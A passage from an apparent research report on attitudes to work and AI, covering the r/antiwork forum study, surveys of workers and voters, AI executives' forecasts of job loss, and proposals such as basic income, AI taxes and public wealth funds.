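The split can occur among people with the same goals. In *Why left-wing parties are not pushing for GenAI*, written for the Berlin research group AlgorithmWatch in autumn 2025, Nicolas Kayser-Bril asked Williams why the left was not celebrating generative AI. Williams answered that left-wing full automation would require putting AI under the people's control, presumably through a state or an international body. Kayser-Bril did not find this outlandish, since European states ran radio and television for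 decades, but he found little sign of parties working towards it. Germany's Social Democrats promised in 2024 that digital productivity gains would shorten working time, then dropped the phrase from their 2025 programme. The left-wing party Die Linke put sharing the benefits of AI at the end of a 60-page manifesto.

Kayser-Bril also doubted that AI could replace workers on any meaningful scale, and thought that owning it might be more like owning nuclear waste than nuclear power. The rise in Remote Labor Index scores since then weakens that doubt considerably, but does not affect his other complaint, that the parties have no serious plan for sharing the gains.

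### AI on the r/antiwork forum

The largest forum for anti-work opinion is r/antiwork, on Reddit. American communists and environmentally minded anarchists started it in 2013 to question work itself, according to Overland's *Does r/antiwork work?*. They discussed Marx, Bertrand Russell's essay in praise of idleness, and the future of work under robots and AI. USC Annenberg's *Is antiwork a movement or a moment?* reports that the forum grew from about 80,000 members to 2.2 million during the pandemic. Its motto is still "Unemployment for all, not just the rich!", but the newcomers mostly posted about bad managers, labour law and unions.

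For *Stuck in the Turing Matrix*, the anthropologist Samuel Collins (2026) collected 8,263 posts, comments and replies about AI that users of the forum wrote between June 2024 and March 2025. He used NodeXL, a network-mapping program, to count pairs of words that appeared together. An algorithm then divided the network into groups, searching for the division in which the share of links inside groups most exceeded what chance would produce. Collins gave each of the ten largest groups a theme based on its ten most common word pairs.

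| Group | Theme |
|---|---|
| 1 | The suspicious deaths of whistleblowers at Boeing |
| 2 | AI replacing programmers, and AI failing to replace them |
| 3 | Losing work to AI, and having to correct its mistakes |
| 4 | Billionaires using AI to fire workers out of greed |
| 5 | AI making hiring decisions |
| 6 | AI causing overwork |
| 7 | AI reading job applications, and applicants using AI to write them |
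| 8 | Employers advertising jobs that they do not fill |
| 9 | Workers getting no share of the profits from AI |
| 10 | Programs that detect AI writing at work |

Some users hoped that AI would give workers more leisure, but none of the ten largest groups was mainly about that hope. Most of the discussion was about harm at work, including the failure to share profits, which post-work writers say must be shared. Collins got similar results from 4,426 posts on a forum for professors, who mostly complained about students' use of AI. People who reject work are therefore not unusual in complaining about AI.

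The second group is the most relevant to beliefs about capability, since one cluster covered both AI replacing programmers and AI failing to replace them. These need not conflict, because AI that does a job badly can still replace people. Posters complained that AI-generated code did not work and was laborious to debug. Some of these complaints were probably fair at the time, given how poorly AI agents did on the Remote Labor Index later that year.

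Collins's method cannot show how many users held either view, or whether the same people held both. It relies on word pairs, which can show what people discuss but not what they think about it. For example, "AI will replace programmers" and "AI will never replace programmers" share nearly all their words. Collins assigned the themes himself and does not report that anyone else checked them. One of the ten groups was almost entirely about Boeing, so the search brought in a lot of unrelated material. People who post on such a forum are also a self-selected minority of its members, and an even smaller share of workers in general. Collins was studying how people judge whether content is authentic or deceptive, not measuring opinions about what AI can do.

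### What workers and the public say they want

Surveys of wider groups suggest that many people want less drudgery and few want to stop working. Shao and colleagues asked workers how much they would want an AI system to do a task if the system could do so completely, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). Workers favoured automation, meaning an average score above 3, for 46.1% of their tasks. Only about 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, so most of the enthusiasm was moderate.

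Before answering, the workers considered whether they enjoyed the task and whether automation threatened their job. Their main reason, more time for valuable work, came up in 69% of the answers that scored 3 or higher. They wanted better work, and the researchers did not ask whether they would like to give up their jobs. When asked how they imagined using AI every day, 28% expressed worries or dislike. Of these, 45% distrusted its accuracy or ability (about 13% of everyone surveyed) and 23% feared losing their jobs (about 6%). The survey covered only tasks done on a computer, and the researchers recruited partly through online work platforms, whose users may be more comfortable with software than most people.

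Bharat Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports a poll that comes closer to the post-work question. Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world in which robots and AI do almost all paid work. Young people and non-voters were the most likely to welcome the freedom to pursue their own interests, but fewer than 30% of either group did so. Respondents preferred a job guarantee, in which the government provides work for people who need it, to a universal basic income. Consistent Democratic voters leaned towards the basic income, while Trump voters, swing voters and non-voters preferred guaranteed jobs.

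The same respondents were much closer to Bastani on ownership. They most often said that every citizen should own an equal share of the robots and AI systems, and even more wanted AI companies to share their profits with the public. Among Trump voters, too, more supported broad sharing than private ownership.

Respondents to the poll were considering an imaginary world, and their answers might change if they had lived on a reliable basic income for a few years. One of Ramamurti's readers also pointed out that the choice between a job guarantee and a basic income left out shorter working weeks. Lafargue's three-hour day was a proposal of that kind, and it might appeal to people who value having a job but want to spend less time at it.

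### Wishful thinking about capability

A dislike of work could distort judgements of AI in two ways. People who long to stop working may believe AI is progressing quickly because they want that to be true. People who consider much employment pointless may take AI's ability to do a job as proof that the job never mattered.

In the appendix to *The Right to Be Lazy*, Lafargue recalled Aristotle's remark that masters would need no slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves, and declared that "Aristotle's dream is our reality". Yet he had earlier cited census figures showing 642,607 people working in textile factories. He was writing a polemic, so he may not have meant the claim literally.

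Other evidence counts against a simple link between hating work and expecting machines to replace it. Black hated work but expected little from computers. The r/antiwork banner called for universal unemployment, but the forum's users mostly complained that AI made their jobs worse or did them badly. Wishful thinking may affect only people who expect an income after the jobs have gone, and Collins's study cannot identify them.

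The belief in rapid automation extends well beyond people who want to abolish employment. Aaron Benanav's *Automation and the Future of Work* groups Srnicek and Williams with the American politician Andrew Yang and the former union leader Andy Stern, who foresee a similar upheaval but want to keep some form of capitalism. Some AI executives, who have products to sell, now promise a future without work too.

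Causation could also run the other way. A person who concludes from test results that most jobs will disappear has a reason to look for something good in that, and may come to like the idea of life without work. People could come to Danaher's two claims, that mass unemployment is possible and that work is bad, in either order. But he defends them separately, so a reader can accept one without the other.

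The second kind of distortion rests on a mistake about what makes a job pointless. Graeber's test was to ask what would happen if everyone who did a job vanished, along with whatever they produced. When AI takes over a translator's job, readers still get the translation, and they still need it. Graeber also said that machines had taken over the *productive* jobs while pointless ones multiplied. If managers keep some employees mainly to make themselves look important, those employees might keep their jobs even if a program could do their paperwork.

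This mistake could make people either overrate or underrate AI. Someone who thinks office work is mostly empty may expect AI to replace it within a year. Someone else may decide that any task AI performs must have been trivial, so that no success counts as evidence of ability. The evidence for either habit is again anecdotal. On Libcom, a reader of Graeber's essay calculated, apparently half in jest, that up to 71% of the British economy was "bullshit", but admitted that the categories probably included doctors and nurses. The comment shows how loosely people can apply the label, but it was written long before ChatGPT and is not evidence of how its writer would judge AI.

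Shao and colleagues nearly collected the evidence needed to test for wishful thinking, but they asked only the specialists, not the workers, to rate AI's ability on each task. A direct test would ask people how small an income they would accept to stop working, then ask them to predict AI's scores on tests whose results come out later. If wishful thinking affects their predictions, the people keenest to stop working should predict scores that are too high. The predictions have to be checked against the results because hopeful people can be right. Someone who expected rapid progress in October 2025 merely because they wanted to quit their job would have forecast the next year's Remote Labor Index scores better than a careful sceptic.

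## Company leaders who predict mass job loss and propose to share the gains

Post-work writers hoped for machines that could replace most human labour, and several people who run AI companies now think they are close to building them. The best known are Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI. All three have predicted heavy job losses and suggested ways to support people who lose their income, though Altman has since become less worried about jobs.

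### Amodei's warning

In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push American unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. In a labour force of about 170 million, that would mean 17 to 34 million unemployed, compared with about 7 million in autumn 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), which published the interview, suggested that companies might first stop creating posts, then stop replacing people who left, and finally replace their remaining staff with AI. The public might notice only at the last stage, since the earlier ones involve no layoffs.

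Amodei set out his reasoning in a long essay of January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Earlier machines took over particular kinds of work and left people free to move to others. He gave four reasons why AI might differ:

- It is improving faster than people can retrain.
- It covers most mental work at once, so somebody who leaves finance may find that AI has also reached law and consulting.
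- It is rising from weak to strong performance in many fields together, which threatens less able workers everywhere and not just people with one outdated skill.
- Developers can study each model's failures and train the next model to avoid them, so the tasks left to people may not stay theirs for long.

He feared that this could create a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low pay.

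By May 2026 Amodei sounded more hopeful. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, quotes him citing the Jevons paradox, named after a Victorian economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. If AI does 90% of a job, Amodei said, people will spend all their time on the other 10% and get through about ten times as much. This saves every job only if demand also grows tenfold, to match output per worker.

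In June, Amodei returned to the darker view in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writing that there was a "decent possibility" of lasting job loss whatever companies and governments do, because AI broadly replicates human thinking. He also argued that AI may advance too fast for the Jevons effect to protect workers. In December, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace*, he said risks to employment might affect how quickly companies introduce AI in the United States, but he opposed a pause by the American AI industry alone.

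The five-year period in his forecast ends in May 2030, so the forecast has not failed, but unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, which is no sign of it coming true. His description of what AI can do has been more accurate so far. In the June essay he wrote that AI was already writing most of the code at major AI companies.

### Altman's change of mind

In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) predicted that software would do more and more of people's work, that power would shift from workers to owners, and that most people would end up worse off unless governments responded. He wanted to tax companies and land and pay the proceeds to every adult.

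Five years later Altman told a banking conference in Sydney that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong". Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026) reports that he thought OpenAI had been roughly right about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He drew on his own experience of letting an AI answer his messages, with the replies labelled as AI-written, and concluded that people care about dealing with a person. That preference may protect a chief executive, whose correspondents want his attention in particular, better than it protects a clerk who processes claims.

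Altman said in Sydney that the risk might still materialise. In October, Fore (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his 'chronic disappointment' in Gen Z* that he expected AI to upend jobs and wanted young people to respond by starting businesses. This advice to individuals does not address what happens to people whose businesses fail.

### Musk's "universal high income"

Musk makes the largest promise of the three. At a technology conference in Paris in May 2024, he said that in a good future probably none of us would have a job, and that people would receive a "universal high income" rather than a basic one. At an investment forum in Washington in November 2025, he predicted that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years, and that people would do it for pleasure, like playing sport or growing vegetables.

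The promise depends on robots making everything, including more robots, so that goods become cheap enough for a modest payment to buy a great deal. Altman made a similar argument about houses in 2021, when he imagined robots building them from local materials with solar power. But people would still compete for things robots cannot make more of, such as land in central London. Musk's forecast also requires machines to do far more than Amodei's does, because AI that only does office work could cause mass unemployment without making food or housing cheap. Even if goods became abundant, the robots would have owners, and in those two appearances Musk did not explain how those owners would come to share the output.

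### Which proposals fit which future

Anthropic and OpenAI have been more specific. In April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a short paper of policy ideas that the company describes as early and exploratory. In June Anthropic (2026) issued an economic policy framework that matches its proposals to levels of unemployment.

At about 5% unemployment, Anthropic recommends wage insurance, training grants and investment accounts for every American. At about 10%, it would extend unemployment benefits, pay people who have used them up, and support rules that slow the replacement of workers at all firms at once, since a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to the others. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, Anthropic would consider a basic income, public investment funds and new taxes, though it does not yet endorse any of them.

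| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | What AI must do for it to make sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Taxpayers, perhaps mainly companies and investors | Everyone, with or without a job | Permanently reduce the need for workers while creating enough wealth to tax |
| Tax on automation or AI use | AI companies, or their customers through higher prices | Whoever the government chooses | Earn large sums, or replace workers whose taxes fund the state |
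| Public stake in AI companies | Current shareholders, or the government if it buys the shares | Citizens, through dividends | Bring lasting profits to the companies in which the public owns shares |
| Wage insurance | The government | People who move to a worse-paid job | Displace workers but leave other jobs for them |
| Shorter hours on full pay | Employers, possibly with a subsidy | People who keep their jobs | Raise output per hour while employers still need people |

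Wage insurance and shorter hours make sense if AI changes jobs, while a basic income large enough to live on makes sense if AI removes them. A government that prepared only for the wrong outcome could waste money or leave people without help.

### The cost of a basic income

According to the notes in Scrapbox's *Moore's Law for Everything*, in 2021 Altman valued American companies at about $50 trillion and privately owned land at about $30 trillion, and assumed that both would double in ten years. He proposed an annual tax of 2.5% on the value of each, with companies paying in shares and landowners in cash. On the doubled total of $160 trillion, the tax would raise $4 trillion a year, or $16,000 for each of 250 million adults. Altman's own estimate was $13,500, and he allowed for lower land prices caused by the tax and an exemption for smaller companies.

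Paying $13,500 a year to each of 250 million adults would cost about $3.4 trillion, roughly a tenth of US GDP. The writer Benjamin Todd estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. That revenue would have to grow 34-fold to match the cost, even if the government took all of it and left nothing for chips or salaries.

So for now a basic income would have to be funded by taxes on the whole economy. Amodei suggests taxing relevant companies or raising capital gains tax, and Altman's plan taxed all large companies, not only those that make AI. A payment this large therefore requires AI both to remove the jobs and to make the country much richer. If AI replaced workers without adding much output, more people would need the payment but the economy could barely afford it. Anthropic acknowledges this and writes that its plans would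 have to change if job losses came with inflation or a fiscal crisis.

Altman also helped to fund a basic income trial. Vivalt and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, compared 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois who received $1,000 a month for three years with 2,000 who received $50 a month. Those who got the larger payment worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week. The payments did not make them give up work, but the trial could not show how people would behave if a whole country received a basic income and higher taxes paid for it.

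### Taxing AI use

In the Axios interview, Amodei suggested a "token tax" that would send about 3% of AI companies' revenue from their models to the government for redistribution. He pointed out that this was against his own financial interest. Axios wrote that the tax could raise trillions of dollars. On revenue of $100 billion, it would raise $3 billion, or $12 for each American adult. Raising $1 trillion in a year would require revenue of about $33 trillion, more than the American economy now produces annually.

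The better reason for such a tax is that governments depend on taxing wages. Anthropic notes that the United States taxes labour more heavily than capital. Suppose, for illustration, that the state takes 30% of wages and 20% of profits. When an employer replaces an employee paid £50,000 with software and keeps the saving as profit, the tax on that money falls from £15,000 to £10,000, just as the state has to start supporting the former employee.

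A tax on tokens would fall equally on a hospital that uses AI to help its doctors and a call centre that uses it to dismiss its staff. The tax on automated labour that OpenAI's paper suggests would be better targeted, but officials would have to decide which software had replaced somebody. They could not count jobs that were never created, such as a bookkeeper's job at a company that has always used accounting software. Companies could also avoid a tax on AI firms' revenue by running freely available models on their own computers.

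### Owning part of the companies

OpenAI's paper proposes a public wealth fund that AI companies would help to start, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). The fund would pay its returns directly to citizens, as Alaska has done with part of its oil wealth since 1982. The Decoder reports that OpenAI admits the gains from AI may otherwise concentrate in a few firms, including OpenAI. Tech Policy Press criticises the mechanisms as vague.

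Fortune reported in June 2026 that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to pay people $1,000 a year from a government stake in AI companies. Paying only adults would cost $250 billion a year, and a fund that paid out 4% of its value annually would need about $6.25 trillion to cover that. Reuters has reported that OpenAI might seek a valuation of $1 trillion when it sells shares. If the public owned all of a company worth that much and drew 4% a year, each adult would get $160 a year.

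Altman's 2021 version would build up the public's stake gradually. If a company issued new shares worth 2.5% of its value every year, its existing owners would hold about 78% of it after ten years if they got none of the new shares. The public gains only if the company remains valuable. If competition drives down the price of AI, the benefits will go to customers, and a fund of AI shares could do badly.

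Anthropic prefers to start with individual accounts. The federal government already puts money into investment accounts for newborn children. Current rules let these accounts hold index funds but not a stake in AI companies alone. Anthropic wants to extend the accounts to all working-age adults and let people spend the money on retraining or moving house. It accepts that the accounts would grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon. At 7% a year, $1,000 invested at birth becomes about $3,400 by age 18.

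### Wage insurance and shorter hours

Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and accept a lower-paid one. Amodei describes a scheme that would cover the difference. If a paralegal on $60,000 lost her job and found another at $40,000, the government would pay her $20,000 a year for a limited time. This would give her a reason to take the new job and start learning it instead of holding out for her old salary. Actual schemes have been less generous. An American programme for older workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade paid half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years, so her payments would have ended after one year.

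Anthropic cites American research suggesting that wage insurance raises employment enough to pay for itself, through lower spending on unemployment benefits and higher income tax revenue, but finds the evidence from Canada and Germany less encouraging. The policy does not help people who cannot find a job. Anthropic accepts that tying support to employment could do harm if few jobs remain, and expects to phase out some of its early measures in that case.

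Poor design can also keep people from collecting the money. At an event with Amodei in May 2026, Jamie Dimon, head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, pointed to American aid for workers displaced by trade with Mexico and Canada. He conceded that the aid had failed because the benefits were too hard to get (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI's paper proposes trials of a 32-hour, four-day week on full pay. An employee who moves from 40 hours to 32 on the same salary costs 25% more per hour, so she must produce 25% more per hour for the employer to break even. AI might make that possible, but an employer who gets the extra output may prefer to keep the fifth day as well. In July, Altman said that he did not expect AI to bring a four-hour week. Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to …*, treats this as abandoning the proposal, but it is compatible with trying a four-day week.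 Altman also predicted that people would be busier than they expected and secretly happy about it, which does little to support his company's proposal.

### Disagreement inside the industry and among economists

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. Huang expects AI to change every job, including his own, but argues that companies tend to hire more people when they become more productive. He also accused Amodei of believing AI is so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it, which Anthropic denied. Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, sided with Huang. LeCun doubts that language models alone will lead to human-level intelligence, and has urged the public to listen to economists about jobs instead of computer scientists like himself.

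Huang has an interest here too, because Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry and would lose business if alarm about jobs led governments to slow the industry down.

Amodei also faces disagreement within his own company. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. He found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among workers in less exposed jobs. Lichtenberg adds that McCrory found no occupation in the Labor Department's database for which Claude handled every task, and that he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. McCrory did see weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs, and he said the outlook could change if AI began to automate innovation.

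Some economists expect slow change because they estimate that companies will automate a small share of tasks and save a modest amount on each. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect about 20% of work tasks and that companies would find it worth automating 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. If the average cost saving on each is 14.4%, total productivity rises by about 0.66% over the decade. Doubling both the number of tasks and the saving would raise the gain only to about 2.6%.

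Those inputs came from studies of early tools, and the calculation leaves out any gains from AI speeding up science or helping to build better AI. It also estimates output, not jobs. Acemoglu has long warned about machines just good enough to replace workers but that add little to production. A modest productivity gain could therefore come with painful displacement, and redistribution proposals handle that case worst.

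Other economists have modelled faster change. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), which Anthropic cites, includes scenarios in which output doubles while wages collapse. The disagreement is mostly about how many tasks AI will take over and how soon, and 2026 unemployment data cannot settle it.

### Are the warnings advertising?

Company leaders who predict that AI will cause mass job loss are also implying that their product is very valuable. American employers pay roughly $13 trillion a year in wages and salaries. If AI replaced a tenth of that and AI companies collected half the saving, as Doctorow says they promise investors, they would earn $650 billion a year, more than six times what OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July. Axios noted that Amodei gave his warning after a day on stage promoting his company's ability to automate work. Quartz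 described the January essay as coming from a podium built with venture capital.

Amodei told Axios that critics dismiss warnings of mass job loss as hype, and asked them to consider what would follow if the warnings were right. According to Fortune (2026), he and Anthropic's other founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. This reduces their personal reason to exaggerate, but it does not remove the company's need to attract investors and customers.

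But a seller can impress investors without predicting unemployment. He can promise that AI will make each employee five times as productive and leave investors to work out the effect on payroll. Predicting mass unemployment adds the risk of taxes and regulation, and it frightens the employees who have to use the product. In August 2026 Altman complained that the industry had dwelt on extinction and job losses and failed to explain the benefits of AI, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026). Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* reports that he regrets having made the technology seem "scary".

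The timing of the statements offers a rough test of whether predictions of job loss attract shareholders. If they did, executives should have made more of them as they prepared to sell shares to the public. iFeng's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026) relays a report by Business Insider that they did the opposite, and talked more about productivity and sharing the gains. Altman's remarks in Sydney fit this pattern, since OpenAI was then preparing to file for a stock market listing. Amodei does not fit it well, because he repeated his warning in June 2026, five months before Anthropic sold shares.

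The test cannot rule out that the warnings helped earlier, when the companies were raising money from private investors, who may tolerate more drama than pension funds. It also does not show that the softer message is the honest one, because a company about to list has reasons to reassure people. Amodei rejects the idea that AI has a public relations problem. He thinks people are worried because they correctly see the risks, and that their pressure on companies is democracy working as it should.

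A story from Amodei's time at OpenAI can still damage him. In November 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he had suggested immersive video games for people made jobless by AI. Thakker (2026), in *Amodei Video Games for AI Job Losses*, warns that parts of the story remain unconfirmed. In the June essay Amodei took the loss of work more seriously, and wrote that people's need for meaning and purpose was ultimately more important than their need for money.

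### A forecast tied to a programme

In 1964 the Triple Revolution committee predicted the end of most jobs and, in the same memorandum, asked the government for a guaranteed income. AI companies have similarly paired their forecasts with remedies. AlgeriaTech's *A 13-Page Blueprint for the Intelligence Age* reports that Axios called OpenAI's proposals "distinctly Sanders-coded". *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* argues that every proposal matches a bill that Congress has debated and failed to pass.

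When company leaders tie a forecast of mass job loss to a proposal for sharing the gains, the forecast becomes harder to discuss on its merits. A conservative who hears that AI will soon replace most office workers, and that the country therefore needs a wealth fund and higher taxes on capital, may doubt the forecast because he dislikes the policies. Psychologists call this solution aversion. A socialist who has wanted a basic income for years may be tempted to accept the forecast because it supports that policy.

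The programme may also include measures that benefit the company itself. Tech Policy Press points out that, in its paper, OpenAI asks governments to expand energy supplies for AI more quickly, with subsidies and lighter regulation. A labour critic can agree with OpenAI about taxing capital and still suspect that accepting its forecast helps it build data centres. Someone who distrusts the company may reject the forecast along with its proposals.

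Party positions are not completely fixed. In June 2026 President Donald Trump said he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back" to the public, which he predicted would make the public very rich (Fortune, 2026). If Republicans saw a public dividend as their own idea, they would have less reason to resist the forecast of mass job loss behind it.

People can also prepare for a forecast they do not believe. The economist Kathryn Anne Edwards told Platformer that she rejects the idea that AI will leave American workers permanently unemployable, but she thinks the country is badly unprepared for mass unemployment and wants to overhaul unemployment insurance and healthcare. Sceptics can also support Anthropic's idea of linking benefits to the unemployment rate. Someone who expects 4% unemployment can agree to automatic help at 10%, because the government will never have to pay it if they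 are right.

This does not work for every proposal. Anthropic wants to open investment accounts before any disruption is visible, because the accounts need years to grow. Voters would therefore have to commit money while unemployment is low, and would be more likely to do so if they already believed the forecast or wanted the accounts even without AI.

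## Whether fear for jobs explains hostility to AI

Most Americans believe a mild version of the executives' forecast. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and only 5% expected more (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Asked about the growing use of AI in daily life, 52% felt more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. Another 37% felt equally concerned and excited, and 9% felt more excited.

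Merchant and Altman, who agree on little else, both think that executives' talk of job loss has hurt AI's reputation. Polls partly support this view. Job loss is the most common worry about AI, and it has probably contributed to the recent change of mood among young adults. But retired people are among the most wary of AI, and the AI issue that mattered most to voters in November 2026 was data centres, whose supporters value them for the jobs they bring.

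### Concern and job fear since 2021

The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Between 2024 and 2026 the share expecting fewer jobs rose by seven points, but overall concern rose by only one. If fear for jobs were the main cause of concern, the two figures should have risen together.

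The national average hides large differences by age.

| Age | More concerned than excited, 2024 | 2026 | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 39% | 55% | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 47% | 51% | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 56% | 47% | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 59% | 59% | 58% | 63% |

Adults under 30 had the largest rise in both columns, 16 points in concern and 12 in expected job loss. Adults aged 50 to 64 had the smallest rise in expected job loss, three points, and their concern fell by nine. The other two groups fall in between, and all four rank in the same order on both measures. This would happen by chance about one time in 24, and each figure could be off by several points, so this is suggestive evidence that job fears affect concern. Gallup (2026), in its annual survey with Bentley University, also found that attitudes had cooled most among young adults.

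People aged 65 and over were the most concerned about AI but the least likely to expect fewer jobs. Most of them have retired, so fear for their own jobs cannot explain their concern, though some may be afraid for their grandchildren's jobs.

### The country's jobs and one's own

Fewer people report fear as poll questions get closer to their own job. In a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 53% of Americans worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work (Konduparty, 2026). Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March poll of 1,397 adults in which 70% thought AI would reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of those with jobs were concerned that it might make their own obsolete. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports Gallup's latest finding that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their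 job obsolete, up seven points in a year. In Bloom and Makridis's Gallup panel, only 13% to 14% thought this was *likely*.

Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, thinks people are more willing to predict a tougher job market than to expect to lose out themselves. Some people are probably overconfident, but it can also be correct to expect a tougher market and think your own job will probably survive. If 100 workers know that AI will eliminate ten of their jobs, they should all expect fewer jobs, but each should put their own risk at one in ten. The questions also cover different periods. Pew asked about the next 20 years, and someone aged 60 can expect heavy job losses by 2046 without fearing for her own job.

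Jobs can still matter to people's view of AI even if they have little fear of losing their own. Political scientists have long found that many voters judge governments more by the national economy than by their own finances, a pattern called *sociotropic* voting. Similarly, a tenured teacher may resent AI because of what she expects it to do to her students.

Job loss was also the most common fear in the largest of these surveys. Anthropic (2026) commissioned YouGov to survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Job loss worried 64%, ahead of people losing the ability to think for themselves (56%) and misinformation (52%). It was the top fear in every state, ranging from 71% in Iowa to 57% in Mississippi. Anthropic counted anyone above the lowest point of the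 scale as worried, so the 64% includes people who were only mildly worried.

Surveys ask about different fears, so they seem to disagree about which workers are most afraid. In Anthropic's survey, people with postgraduate degrees were nearly ten points more worried about AI and jobs than people with no education beyond high school. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposes federal limits on state AI laws, asked registered voters how worried they were that AI would take their own job within two years. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports that 27% were fairly or very worried, but only about one in five of those with a college degree were. Graduates may see a general threat to office work and still feel secure for the next two years.

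The evidence is similarly mixed on whether people who use AI worry less about their jobs. Anthropic found that 54% of people who used it at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who never used it. But Makridis (2026), in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, reports that frequent users were more than twice as likely as occasional users to fear losing their own job within five years. A programmer who uses AI all day may like it and also know better than most people how much of her job it can do. The daily users in Anthropic's data were also 16 points less likely to worry about losing the ability to think for themselves, the same gap as for jobs. They seem to have a more positive view of AI in general, so the figure on jobs may be weak evidence of what they have learned at work.

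### How the parties changed places

In Pew's surveys of 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By 2025 the parties were level. Democrats were more negative in three polls in 2026, though the size of the gap depends heavily on the question: a Harris Poll survey for Axios (2026), YouGov's (2026) poll for *The Economist*, and a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, described in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

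| Poll | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2025 (Tech Brew) | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% |
| Anthropic, late 2025 | Worried about job loss | 67% | 62% |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Very concerned about AI | 49% | 28% |
| Harris, May 2026 (Axios) | AI will harm their career opportunities and wages | 40% | 32% |
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
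| Reuters/Ipsos, June 2026 (Konduparty) | Worried about job loss in the household | 61% | 47% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 (Fortune) | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% |

The two parties' supporters did not change occupations on a large scale between 2023 and 2026, so work alone cannot explain why they swapped positions on AI. The presidency did change hands, and Axios suggests that Donald Trump's support for the industry may have reassured some Republicans. In 2024 OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 it was 12 points higher. The gap was one point for Anthropic, which had angered the administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Republicans were also more likely to have at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI well, at 54% compared with 36% of Democrats,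 according to Pew figures cited by the Washington Times (2026).

Bloom and Makridis show that differences in education and work can account for a partisan gap in AI use. In 2024 and 2025, Democrats in the Gallup panel were 4.8 percentage points more likely than Republicans to use AI at work at least a few times a week. But 57% of the Democrats had a college degree, compared with 30% of the Republicans, and frequent use was about 16 points more common among graduates than among workers who had never been to college. Multiplying the 27-point difference in the share of graduates by the 16-point difference in use gives about 4.4 points, nearly the whole gap. When Bloom and Makridis compared people of similar backgrounds in the same kinds of occupation and industry, Democrats were 2.1 points less likely to use AI often.

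Fear of losing one's job follows a different pattern. Through 2025 the parties' supporters gave answers too close to tell apart statistically, but a newer version of the paper reports a gap of 4.2 points by early 2026, which differences in education and occupation do not explain. Because the gap opened within a few months, it probably owes more to the news and party leaders than to changes at work. It is still much smaller than the 14-point gap in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, which asked people with and without jobs about their whole household.

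### Four sets of beliefs about AI and the economy

Levels of worry vary by party and age. In November 2023, Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three other political scientists surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about what they thought AI would do, and to whom. The survey was for *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, later published in *Public Opinion Quarterly*. It asked whether AI would replace workers or help them, and how it would affect wages, hiring, prices and product quality.

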